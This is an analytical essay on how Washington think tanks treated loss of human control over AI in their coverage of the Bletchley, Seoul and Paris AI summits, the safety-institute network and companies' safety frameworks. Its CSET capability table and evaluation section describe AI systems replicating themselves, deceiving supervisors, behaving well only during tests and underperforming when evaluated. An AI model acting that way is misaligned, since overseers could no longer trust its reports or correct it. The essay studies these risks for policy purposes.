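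The editors left control out of this item too, although the order lists evasion of human control through deception as one of three example dangers that define the models it covers. They mentioned dangerous biological materials, discrimination, fraud and job displacement. Both official texts they condensed refer to control, but they omitted it from both summaries and kept biology in one. That is a slight sign of what they thought their readers cared about.

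A third item reported that 45 countries had joined the United States in endorsing a declaration on the military use of AI. At about 150 words, it is shorter than the item on Bletchley, but the editors had read the declaration more closely. They compared it with a version from earlier in the year and found that the State Department had removed a call for human involvement in all critical actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as well as a clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment".

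Control in that sense means that commanders keep a person in the decision, rather than that developers keep a system from escaping. Still, the editors evidently noticed when governments deleted words about human control and thought their readers should know. They offered no such reading of the Bletchley Declaration, but it was a new document with no earlier public version to compare it with.

An objection to this reading is that a news digest does not state a position. The policy.ai item was unsigned and meant to tell busy people what had happened, whereas Michael Frank signed his CSIS debrief, chose his own categories and judged the summit. The item also lists outcomes, and loss of control was a topic of discussion, so an editor might have left it out even while thinking it the most important subject at Bletchley.

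The other omissions strengthen the objection. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* counts newly founded institutes among the summit's results, and the editors also left those out. Nobody would conclude from this that CSET saw no point in government institutes for testing AI. Ignorance can't explain the omission of control either, because Sunak had raised the subject in public the week before the summit.

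The silence on loss of control is only weak evidence that the editor dismissed it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an editor who took loss of control seriously would leave it out of an item like this 60% of the time, and an editor who dismissed it would leave it out 80% of the time. A reader who started out undecided between the two should, after seeing the silence, be only about 57% confident that the editor was dismissive.

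The item is much better evidence of what CSET's readers learned than of what its analysts believed. It also shows which of the center's own work the editors thought relevant. Below the three takeaways, they linked to an outside article on the summit and to two CSET publications on managing frontier AI. Both publications had appeared by 2 November, the summit's final day, so neither assesses the summit, but they do cover regulation, which the item left out.

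### Toner and Fist on regulating what nobody yet understands

Helen Toner of CSET and Timothy Fist of CNAS wrote the shorter of the two, a blog post based on workshops that their institutes had held over the summer. The participants included supporters and skeptics of regulating frontier AI, and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors. Toner and Fist made clear that they were speaking only for themselves, not for the other participants. The post ends by disclosing that Toner held an unpaid seat on OpenAI's board.

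Toner and Fist reported in the opening paragraph of *Regulating the AI Frontier* that researchers including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton feared that systems only slightly more advanced than those of 2023 could help people carry out cyber, chemical or biological attacks, or "could even autonomously replicate and cause harm". A system that replicates autonomously copies itself to other computers without being told to. A policy.ai reader who knew Bengio only as the head of a scientific report could learn here that he was worried about losing control of AI.

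After reporting this claim, Toner and Fist gave their own opinion. They wrote that experts disagreed about when "or even whether" such things would happen, but that "it would seem unwise for governments to dismiss concerns of this kind". This is a cautious endorsement of the subject as a matter for governments. It covers misuse and replication together, and the rest of the post doesn't return to replication.

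They spent the rest on how to regulate AI models whose dangers nobody can yet specify. They considered two definitions of frontier AI. A government could regulate any model above some level of risk, or the models at or beyond the current state of the art, whatever their risks turn out to be.

The risk-based definition came from a paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), which gave three examples of dangerous capabilities, the last being "evading human control". Toner and Fist quoted the definition without the examples. Fist co-wrote that paper, so he had already raised that last concern in print, and its absence from most of the blog post can hardly mean that he had dismissed it. We can infer even less from a digest by an unnamed editor.

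Toner and Fist preferred the state-of-the-art definition because it dealt with uncertainty directly. It probably also suits loss of control better, because a rule that applies only to models already known to be dangerous requires evidence first, and evidence was scarcest for this risk. The drawback is that a model stops counting as frontier when better ones appear, even though it is no safer than before. They accepted that governments would probably have to manage both kinds of model, perhaps under separate rules.

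A regulator could identify frontier models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Training compute is easy to measure and tends to rise with capability. But Toner and Fist did not think a compute threshold would be enough for long, since new methods might need less compute and developers might find ways to stay under it. They compared this to the way people split large payments into smaller ones because American banks must report transactions above $10,000.

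Toner and Fist's main proposal was a registry of frontier models, which they called "shovel-ready". Developers would tell the government how much compute a model needed, what data and design it used, how it performed (including in tests for dangerous capabilities), and what they were doing about risk and security. Toner and Fist thought it too early to require particular tests, because nobody had agreed on a suitable set. Developers should report the tests they were already running, and regulators could later require the good ones.

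A registry would help with loss of control, but it would help just as much if misuse were the only danger. It also relies on developers knowing what to test for, which is a bigger weakness for loss of control. Any developer can see the need to check whether a model explains how to make nerve gas, but a developer that never thinks to look for deception has nothing to report. Toner and Fist wanted government experts to make up for such blind spots, but the two fields they named as examples of government expertise, cybersecurity and nuclear technology, mostly concern what people might do with a model.

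Toner and Fist ended by warning that rules for frontier models would cover only a small part of what AI policy must address. Discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly come from less advanced systems, and policymakers who looked only at the frontier would neglect them. Kamala Harris made a similar complaint in London, though Toner and Fist drew the milder conclusion that governments should address both frontier models and less advanced systems. They did not mention China. The only competition they worried about was between AI companies, where large firms might capture the regulator.

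### What to test for, according to "Skating to Where the Puck Is Going"

The other recommended publication, *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going* (CSET, 2023), covers control in much more depth. It came out of a virtual roundtable that CSET and Google DeepMind hosted in July. The title comes from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and expresses the aim of preparing for the AI of the next few years rather than today's. PNNL, a US government laboratory whose chief AI scientist took part, names the ten participants in *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023). Three were from CSET (Toner, Jessica Ji and John Bansemer) and three from DeepMind. The others included Chris Painter of ARC Evals, now called METR.

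In the executive summary, CSET listed what it called dangerous capabilities that companies had begun to look for in their most advanced models. The table, unlike this list, separates misuse from control and explains why each capability might matter for either.

| Capability on CSET's list | Help to a malicious user | Bearing on control |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication (acquiring resources, making copies of itself, adapting to new challenges) | Harmful software that keeps itself running | Switching off one copy no longer stops the system |
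| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help in making them | Little by itself |
| Offensive cyber operations | Attacks on other people's computers | A way out of the computer where its developers run it |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving observers | Fraud and propaganda | Supervisors may believe false reports |
| Long-term planning and error correction | Makes most other tasks easier | The system can pursue an unintended goal over many steps |
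| Situational awareness (understanding its own development, testing and use) | Little by itself | The system could behave well only during tests |

Two entries, autonomous replication and deceiving observers, reappeared six months later in the Seoul ministers' paragraph on evading human oversight. Situational awareness is even harder to explain as a worry about misuse, since criminals gain little from a model that can detect when it is being tested.

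CSET also described five ways in which developers were extending existing systems: adding images and other kinds of data, enabling tool use, deepening reasoning and planning, improving memory, and increasing interaction between AI systems. The reassurance that Josephine Teo's roundtable gave at Bletchley depended partly on the systems' poor planning and limited ability to act. According to the CSET report, developers were already working to improve planning and tool use. A policy.ai reader who opened the report could therefore learn why the reassurance might not last, which Frank's debrief did not explain.

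The participants were surer of the danger than Toner and Fist had been. They called the risks of these new systems "evident", while Toner and Fist had written in their blog post that experts disagreed about whether the risks would ever materialize. This is partly because the roundtable considered a broader set of risks, including malicious use of AI and damage to critical infrastructure, which hardly anyone disputed.

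However, they thought the tests could at best give early warning of some risks, which might then trigger mandatory reporting and further safety measures. Several participants thought the arrangements at the time left too much responsibility to industry. They wanted governments to have enough technical skill to design and run their own tests, and to encourage "or perhaps require" companies to test their models and report any dangerous capabilities. Since those capabilities include replication and deceiving observers, a worry about control is almost the only thing that would explain this request.

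Reliability, meaning whether a system does its job without failing, got less attention. In CSET's *Summary of "Skating to Where the Puck is Going"*, it appears mainly as advice that governments and developers should consider crisis plans for "AI accidents". The summary does not distinguish ordinary malfunctions from cases where a system acts against its developers' wishes. The participants also discussed an analogy with cybersecurity, in which companies disclose flaws in their software without becoming liable for them. PNNL's account adds that the analogy is imperfect because nobody knows how to patch an AI system in the same way. This is a problem for both reliability and control, since people who cannot fix a known flaw do not fully control the system.

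*Opportunities and Risks*, a web page on roundtable discussions, quotes the full report's statement that many more risks will come from how models interact with their environments and with society than from capabilities visible in the models themselves.

The list of capabilities is the strongest sign, among everything the editors recommended alongside the Bletchley item, that people at CSET took loss of control seriously. It does not establish a CSET position, because CSET stated that the report's themes did not necessarily reflect its views or DeepMind's, and linking to the report in a newsletter does not change that. DeepMind, which builds frontier models, also co-hosted the discussion, although the complaint about leaving too much to industry does not favor the company.

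### What Toner told reporters

The same issue of policy.ai lists 15 recent appearances by CSET staff in the press. Judging by the headlines, five were about Biden's executive order and two about the military declaration. No headline mentioned Bletchley. Six of the appearances were by Toner, and three of those, in *The Wire China*, *Nature* and *TIME*, could plausibly have involved the summit.

The *Wire China* article came out on 29 October, before the meeting, so Toner's comments to its reporter, Rachel Cheung, could not have been a judgment on the result. The article was mainly about China's regulation of its own AI industry and its hopes of shaping international rules. The Wire China (2023), in its introduction to the article, attributed to Beijing the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence "if not properly controlled". This is a reported claim about Chinese diplomacy and is not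 evidence of CSET's views. The best remark on the summit itself in Cheung (2023), *The Race to Regulate*, came from Jacob Stokes of CNAS, who called the meeting "a test case" of whether China could engage constructively. Cheung reported that Britain's invitation to China had met resistance at home and from allies, including the United States.

*Nature* covered the executive order and the summit together, and Toner's comments there were about computing. Both governments had promised researchers access to powerful computers. CSET's *The World's Week on AI Safety* quotes her as calling these efforts meaningful for a science that depends on expensive infrastructure. She said researchers had been improving AI systems' performance "just by scaling them up". Bengio, not Toner, raised the issue of control in the article. According to the excerpt in Lifeboat Foundation's *The world's week on AI safety*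 (2023), he thought laws were necessary to guard against future systems that are "smart and hard to control", and he wanted AI companies to spend heavily on proving their products safe, as drug companies do.

*Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) appeared in *TIME* on the summit's first day, but Toner's remarks in it all concern the executive order. She told Henshall that a few companies were in effect telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and thought they might be dangerous. "And that's kind of crazy," she said. The government had responded by demanding more information, much as she and Fist had recommended the week before.

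Her comment applies equally to a model that might slip out of control and one that might help a terrorist, and she did not say which she meant. She was more specific about the order's limits, saying it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed a safety test. A registry of frontier models would have the same gap. Toner and Fist had hoped that their registry would grow into an agency with the knowledge to act on what it learned. Toner told *TIME* that the White House could only begin the work and that it was now up to Congress to reinforce it.

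## Both centers on Seoul: institutes in front, control in the background

The Seoul summit ended on 22 May 2024, and CSIS published an assessment the next day. Allen and Adamson wrote it as five questions and answers, two of them about the first summit, at Bletchley. They thought Seoul had achieved its aim of keeping up Bletchley's momentum, and they based this view almost entirely on the AI safety institutes.

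### The case for a "mini summit"

Allen and Adamson were answering skeptics who, they noted, had expected a diminished and largely irrelevant sequel as recently as late April. Some press coverage was also skeptical. Semafor took the meeting's small size as a sign of shrinking interest in safety, and quoted the technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, who thought movement toward a global AI agreement was "faltering". Allen and Adamson conceded that fewer people had come and that news coverage was slightly down, but the organizers had promised only a mini summit.

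Allen and Adamson's positive argument was that governments' capacity on AI safety would "soon increase dramatically". After Bletchley, only the US and the UK had safety institutes. By the end of Seoul, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced institutes too, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office, set up under the AI Act, would do the same job. Ten countries and the EU had also signed a statement of intent for these bodies to cooperate as a network. In Allen and Adamson's view, the idea of a safety institute was established at Bletchley and "reached significant international scale" at Seoul.

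This is a rather quick inference from announcements to capacity. An institute needs skilled staff, computing power and access to models that companies have not yet released, and Allen and Adamson discussed none of these. The day after the summit, anyone could do little more than count institutes, but that count measures intentions rather than capacity.

Allen and Adamson partly accepted one of the criticisms. Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's president, had opened the summit by presenting innovation and inclusivity as an expansion of its scope. Critics replied that Bletchley had stood out among the many international meetings on AI because it concentrated on safety, and that the extra topics diluted that focus. Allen and Adamson thought the complaint "has some merit", but didn't say how much. Even this grudging concession suggests that they valued the original focus on safety.

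Allen and Adamson's forecast that safety would be only one of five topics in France came from officials who had spoken to CSIS. They also looked for clues in recent remarks by Emmanuel Macron, the French president, who had described an AI "battle" in five areas: talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. Safety was not among them, so they guessed that it might become a subset of governance. This inference was fairly loose, because Macron was talking about France's own ambitions rather than an agenda for other countries. It was still a good forecast of Paris, where the final statement reduced safety to one quality among several.

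### The outcome they never named

Allen and Adamson wrote that Seoul had "at least two substantive outcomes". They introduced the growth in institutes with "first", but no "second" follows. The second outcome was most likely the network, which they described a few sentences later, though they may have had the AI companies' promises in mind and lost the passage in editing. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* also counted two major outcomes, the network and the companies' voluntary standards.

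Allen and Adamson did not discuss the Frontier AI Safety Commitments or the Ministerial Statement. They told readers that ministers had met in Seoul, but not that the ministers had written about AI systems evading human oversight. The UK government's official page for the event, *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, features the ministers' work on severe risks and the companies' promises alongside the network, so neither was obscure. Haste could explain why they missed the ministers' text, which was a day old, but it explains less well why they missed the commitments, which the two host governments had announced on the first day.

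Allen and Adamson did not name any specific danger from AI, not even biological weapons or cyberattacks, the usual examples in Washington. Their omission of control therefore doesn't suggest that they were avoiding that subject in particular. They also used "AI safety" throughout without defining it, which makes the article hard to place among the possible readings of loss of control. They plainly took AI safety seriously as a field of policy, but the article would read the same if misuse were the only risk, so it is impossible to tell whether they thought AI safety included machines that resist correction.

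Allen had another opportunity on 3 June, in The AI Policy Podcast's *AI Seoul Summit, U.S.-China AI Safety Readout, and the Zhousidun Dataset* (2024). According to the timings in the episode notes, the discussion of Seoul lasted just over seven and a half minutes out of 21. The next segment, on talks about AI safety between the United States and China, was nearly a minute longer. The notes promise the summit's "policy outcomes" without listing them, so they do not settle what the second outcome was. Seven minutes is ample time to cover the company commitments, and perhaps evasion of oversight as well. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the article as everything CSIS had to say about Seoul. (By 3 September 2026, CSIS was giving the podcast's headline to METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, so control had by then become a subject in its own right.)

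### CSET before and after the summit

CSET had made Bletchley the second item in its newsletter, *policy.ai*, but the issues just before and after the Seoul summit had no item on it. By then Friedland was writing the newsletter once a month, and each issue had room for only a few government stories.

CSET's May issue came out a few days before the summit. It covered a Senate roadmap on AI legislation, a test flight in which an AI system flew a fighter jet against a human pilot, possible export controls on AI models, and a meeting between American and Chinese officials in Geneva. The Geneva meeting, the most relevant item here, took place on 14 May to discuss AI risk and safety, as Presidents Biden and Xi had arranged the previous November. According to the Chinese account, both sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, China repeated that the United Nations should lead on global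 rules, and its officials complained sternly about American restrictions.

The newsletter acknowledged that none of that was new. But Sam Bresnick of CSET had told the Associated Press that such meetings could give Washington "a better sense of China's approach to defining and mitigating AI risks" and might build trust in the long run. An analyst who thought safety talks were a rival's trap would be unlikely to recommend them as a way to learn about that rival. Bresnick did not say which AI risks he meant, so his comment is evidence against the distraction reading of AI safety in general, but only indirect evidence against the distraction reading of loss of control.

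In June, CSET's newsletter led with propaganda campaigns that used AI, then covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Researchers at Anthropic had identified groups of artificial neurons that corresponded to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and could change their model's behavior by manipulating them. Such work might one day help people detect an AI system that is deceiving them. The newsletter didn't make that connection to control, and its examples of harmful concepts were hate speech and unsafe code.

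The newsletter's longest government item in June was about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to give reasonable assurances that those models were unlikely to cause critical harm. The item contrasted the bill with voluntary federal efforts, citing a White House meeting with technology executives and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It did not mention the new voluntary promises sixteen companies had made only weeks before, which would have fit naturally here even though they were not strictly a federal initiative.

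The newsletter's lists of staff activities don't fill the gap either. In the June issue, CSET listed six press appearances, including Helen Toner in a *Foreign Policy* article on whether talks between the US and China were accomplishing anything, but none of the headlines mentions Seoul. CSET's staff were interested in AI safety, since the same issue announced a report by Tim Rudner and Toner on getting machine learning systems to judge reliably how uncertain they are. It seems more likely that they found the summit unimportant, or that it fell awkwardly between two monthly issues.

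CSET comes closest to discussing Seoul in the entry for the company commitments in AGORA, which its Emerging Technology Observatory runs. The entry's two-sentence summary states that the British and Korean governments announced which companies had signed, and that the document outlines three outcomes the companies are expected to achieve. The commitments themselves list these outcomes as managing the risks of frontier AI, being accountable for doing so, and being open about how they do it.

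The entry also has six "governance strategies" tags, which describe ways of governing AI. The number of tags doesn't show whether the person who applied them thought the commitments covered loss of control. A second editor had not yet checked the tags or the summary. AGORA lists the document as proposed but "not yet enacted", which is odd for promises the companies had already made. This is probably because the database mostly contains laws.

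There is no other known CSET commentary on Seoul, though someone there may well have discussed the summit at an event or in an article with an unrelated headline. On the available evidence, CSET recorded the companies' promises without giving an opinion on them.

### Pageantry or a building block?

Two other Washington institutions reached firmer but conflicting conclusions that October. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024), written for Carnegie's European center, calls the meetings "AI summit pageantry", meaning grand gatherings that often produce only symbolic declarations and voluntary promises. The "arms race" in the title is mainly a competition among governments, international bodies and companies to write the rules for AI.

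Csernatoni complained that Seoul "stopped short of delivering a binding agreement to pause high-risk AI development", as Bletchley had. This is a very demanding standard, and she admitted that the Bletchley Declaration had never aimed to meet it. She argued more modestly, and more convincingly, that without enforcement companies can pick the guidelines they like and ignore the rest.

Still, Csernatoni's own best example of a binding agreement shows that legal force is not enough. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights binds the countries that join it. She praised it as a model but noted that it lacks a strong way to check compliance and that its application to national security is unclear. A treaty with those defects might restrain a company less than a voluntary promise that journalists and customers can check.

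Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* was more hopeful, for much the same reason as Allen and Adamson. Brookings called the institutes "the most concrete outcome" of the process so far. But unlike the CSIS article, it also noted that the institutes were not regulators, and that a network of them would achieve little until its members agreed on which risks were too high and how to test for them.

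Brookings also examined the company commitments more closely than CSIS had. It found them less specific than the promises companies had already made to the White House, which covered hostile testing by experts (red-teaming), watermarking of AI-generated content, and public reports on what models can and cannot do. This is slightly unfair to the Seoul text, which covers all of these subjects in some form, though only in a single long sentence. For Brookings, the new element was the promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which it thought might lead to a common international approach.

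Brookings offered a reason to worry less than Allen and Adamson did that Seoul's broader agenda would dilute the focus on safety. The governments had added innovation and inclusivity but had "little to say about next steps" on either, compared with their plans for safety. So the new topics were in the declarations but had not yet taken much away from the safety work. Brookings still thought the process would succeed only if it stayed focused on safety, and that this would be hard.

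The Brookings analysis also questioned why China attended the meeting in Seoul but did not sign the Seoul Declaration, and suggested that Beijing may have been reluctant to join arrangements it saw as Western. Allen and Adamson had unwittingly given a simpler explanation when they wrote that the hosts had invited China only to the ministerial meeting, whereas the Declaration came from the leaders' session the day before. That does not explain China's absence from the Ministerial Statement, for which the Brookings suggestion may be right.

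The two assessments differ partly because Csernatoni wrote about the companies' promises and did not mention the institutes, while Brookings put the institutes first. The promises are written commitments, whereas the institutes are organizations with staff and laboratories. Neither Csernatoni nor Brookings discussed the ministers' passage on evading human oversight. Brookings came closest when it quoted "meaningful human oversight" from a list of principles, but that phrase describes an aim for people rather than a warning about what a model might do. Allen and Adamson were therefore not unusual in omitting the passage.

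### What became of the institutes

The network first met six months after Seoul. GZERO Media's *National safety institutes — assemble!* reported the Biden administration's plan to host the meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The network had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

The institutes then began dropping the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An anonymous briefing, *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, dates the American change to June 2025 and describes a shift in that institute's mission from evaluating safety toward promoting innovation. In December 2025, the network followed its two founders and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.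 The regulatory news service MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and described it as a "re-focus" that reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Officials also said that public trust was vital to the adoption of AI, which would bring innovation and jobs. The ministers in Seoul had wanted testing to show when a model became too dangerous, whereas the network's new sponsors wanted it to make people confident enough to use AI. The same test can serve both purposes, but an institute that mainly wants to reassure people has less reason to look for problems.

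The name matters less than the fact that the network survived. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul that summer, alongside a major machine learning conference, with the same ten members, including the United States. They had completed their first best-practice guide, for outside organizations that test AI models. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, keep proper records, and get a model to show the full extent of its abilities (capability elicitation).

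This last subject is important for loss of control because a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test. The members also said they would next focus on "agentic capabilities", or what AI can do when it acts on its own. In that sense, the network has moved closer to the concerns of the 2024 Ministerial Statement while dropping the vocabulary of safety.

The first guide came over two years after the statement of intent, though, and it is only advice. France's institute, INESIA, published its own suggestions at the same time for evaluators with limited resources. It suggested they start by asking what decision their results will inform, for whom, and which results would change it, which are uncomfortable questions for a body with no power to stop a release.

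Allen and Adamson were right that the institutes were more than a gesture, and they identified the part of the Seoul summit that lasted. Their prediction of a dramatic increase in capacity looks less certain. There are now more institutes, and they share methods, but better measurement will improve control only if someone is obliged to act on the results.

### What became of the companies' promises

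The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish safety frameworks. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and the same number that December. Two were from Magic and NVIDIA, which joined after Seoul, so ten of the original sixteen signatories had kept the most easily checked part of their promise.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu, and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates as signatories that had published no safety framework. IBM had summarized its existing practices without producing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had written one for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral was the national champion of France, which hosted the Paris summit, the deadline for the frameworks. Brookings had seen Zhipu's signature as a likely "trial balloon", a way for Beijing to find out what would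 happen if leading Chinese firms joined. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later but had not published frameworks either.

METR's comparison from December 2025 shows which severe risks the companies chose to cover.

| Risks covered, apart from misuse | Companies |
|---|---|
| Loss of control or misalignment, by name | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
| Autonomous replication or advanced autonomy | Magic, Microsoft |
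| AI that automates AI research or improves itself, but neither of the above | Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| None of these | Cohere, G42, Meta, NVIDIA |

Only three of the twelve companies named loss of control directly. The count is arguably eight if it includes those that named AI doing its own research, since such AI may advance faster than people can check it. NVIDIA also considers a system's level of autonomy when deciding which risks apply. On either count, some companies went further than the commitments required and others addressed only misuse, as one would expect given that the commitments never mentioned control.

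The companies had promised to abandon any model whose risks they could not contain. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of their frameworks. The four without them included those of Naver and xAI, the two firms that explicitly listed "loss of control" as a risk. This gap is serious because a system may escape its developers' control before release, when a promise not to deploy it does not help.

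The frameworks have since become more detailed but not much stricter. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. But it judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

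It also urged Anthropic to reverse course on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. METR lists four revisions since then. The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach as the science develops if they explain why publicly, but make no exception for a company whose rivals are catching up.

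## CSIS on Paris: safety moves to the side events

Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Wadhwani center, reviewed the Paris summit in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* (February 2025). Like Allen and Adamson after Seoul, she used a question-and-answer format, but she included a danger they had left out, losing control of AI. She reported that people in Paris discussed it at side events while the leaders talked about other things.

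### From safety to adoption

Caroli thought the new name made the shift clear. The British had held an AI Safety Summit and the French held an AI Action Summit, and she took "action" to mean getting people to use AI. Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity. The main themes were innovation and investment, culture, the environment, and making AI available to everyone, including in the Global South.

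The French also decided to "go big", with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Caroli said the British had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, mostly those with more advanced AI, though about 150 representatives seem to have attended. She thought the size of the Paris summit made consensus much harder but helped France attract money to its AI industry. The French government announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

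Caroli explained the agenda by what the host wanted, much as Michael Frank had predicted in 2023 that future hosts would pursue their own national goals. If French ambitions explain why control was missing from the Paris agenda, British ambitions might explain why it was on the agenda at Bletchley. Caroli did not draw this inference, which would be the diplomatic-concession reading.

She counted 61 signatories to the final Paris statement, compared with 29 for Bletchley and 11 for Seoul. The Seoul figure covers only the leaders' Declaration, not the ministers' statement, which used precise language on control. This omission weakens her case, because governments retreated further in the nine months between Seoul and Paris than her readers could tell.

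Caroli also wrote that AI safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. Mark Scott seemed to disagree. In *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), written for the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, he found safety still "baked into" the final statement alongside inclusion and sustainability. But the statement contained no account of what a dangerous model might do or how governments would respond. The few concrete plans Caroli found were for a public-interest AI platform, a network of observatories to study jobs, and more work on AI's environmental impact.

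### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Caroli said that Britain and the United States had "very different reasons" for refusing to sign the statement. A British spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

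Neither complaint mentions losing control of AI, although Britain's could include it. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". (The Royal United Services Institute, or RUSI, a British defense think tank, published the piece as the author's own view.) But the spokesperson did not say which national security questions Britain had in mind.

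The NPR report *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025) gives another explanation for the American refusal. It cites an anonymous White House official who said it would be "inappropriate" to sign before President Trump had his own AI action plan. This is compatible with Caroli's version, since a government can both dislike a text and want to wait.

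Ó hÉigeartaigh relayed a *Times* report that the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If the report is right, American pressure may help explain why the text contains nothing on control. But the French may not have needed persuading, since Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The statement still mentioned the environment, so the organizers did not accept all of the reported American terms.

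### What Caroli said about control herself

Caroli used the phrase "loss of human control" once in her article. Most of the article's other statements about risk are broader or come from other people.

| Statement | Whose claim | Does it concern control? |
|---|---|---|
| Some side events had "a particular focus on loss of human control" | Caroli's, about the events | Yes, but only as a topic that others discussed |
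| Frontier AI's capabilities and risks had grown "enormously" | Caroli's, about AI | Probably, as one risk among several |
| Countries should not sign so vague a statement | Future of Life Institute | Not as she reports it |
| The summit was a "missed opportunity" | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Not as she reports it |

Around 100 side events took place over about ten days, some run by the French government and others independent of it. Caroli described their focus on control and seems to have shared the participants' concern. Two sentences later, she wrote that since Bletchley the capabilities of frontier models had "increased enormously, and so have the risks and the need for guardrails".

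Caroli seems to have believed this herself. It could be read as a summary of what campaigners thought, because it comes between their disappointment with the summit and the Future of Life Institute's appeal to governments. But she said whose opinions those were and did not attribute this one to anyone. She then complained that the leaders had "preferred to talk about action".

If so, she went further than her colleagues had in their articles on the earlier summits. Frank had called the risk of rogue AI theoretical, and Allen and Adamson had named no danger at all. But she wrote about "the risks" in the plural. Loss of control must be one of them, because she had just singled it out, but she did not say that it had grown as fast as the others. She also did not say which guardrails she wanted, and she asked for nothing that only a worry about control would explain. Her article therefore falls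 some way short of the clearest form of the serious-agenda-item reading.

She gave no evidence for "enormously" either. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave some, citing AI systems' astonishing results over the previous three months on tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning designed to be hard for them. Those results support the claim about capabilities, but the claim about risks needs a further argument. The roundtable at Bletchley had more or less supplied it by basing its reassurance on the weaknesses of 2023's models.

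Caroli's account of why campaigners were unhappy is muddled. She wrote that the "main reason" for their "extreme disappointment" with the declaration was the side events' attention to frontier risks. Presumably she meant they were disappointed that this discussion had stayed at the side events. The criticisms she then reported are about the summit as a whole. The Future of Life Institute found the text vague and unambitious, and Amodei's two words could apply to almost anything. She introduced his opinion with "even", which seems to give it extra weight because he runs an AI company.

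In her last answer, Caroli said the safety discussion had moved to the side events, where Yoshua Bengio, whose *International AI Safety Report* had come out a week earlier, was "omnipresent". AI companies showed new products at the summit itself, and none presented its safety framework there. Caroli concluded that the people still discussing safety were "very motivated" but far from the center of the summit.

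### Vance's case for opportunity

JD Vance opened his roughly fifteen-and-a-half-minute speech by saying he would talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, which he described as the title of an earlier conference. His full argument, transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), is more careful than that line suggests.

Vance began with the benefits. He thought AI could bring a new industrial revolution, comparable to that of the steam engine, with gains in jobs, health care and national security. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" by discouraging the risk-taking that progress needs. By this argument, delay also does harm, which a government will miss if it considers only the dangers of AI.

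He then said that those demanding the rules were very often companies that already dominated the market, and that when such a company asks for safety regulation, politicians should consider whether it would benefit the public or the company. This is his best point. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who wanted frontier AI regulated, also worried that large firms might capture the regulator. But a company can profit from a safety rule and still be right about the danger, so his point is a reason to look closely at how a rule works and who wrote it.

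Vance came closest to calling safety a distraction when he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda, and that partnering with them "never pays off in the long-term". He did not name China, but his references to subsidized 5G equipment left little doubt that he meant it.

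He ended by saying that his approach did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters". His claim was about priorities, so it would be unfair to quote him as saying that AI is safe.

None of this deals with loss of control, which he never mentioned. The burdensome rules he named were the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR. Someone could agree with him about both and still want governments to test whether a model evades oversight. He closed with a story about the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, saying that such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty in the right ones. The comparison is fair for misuse but doesn't cover loss of control because, unlike a sword, an AI system might act against the wishes of the person using it.

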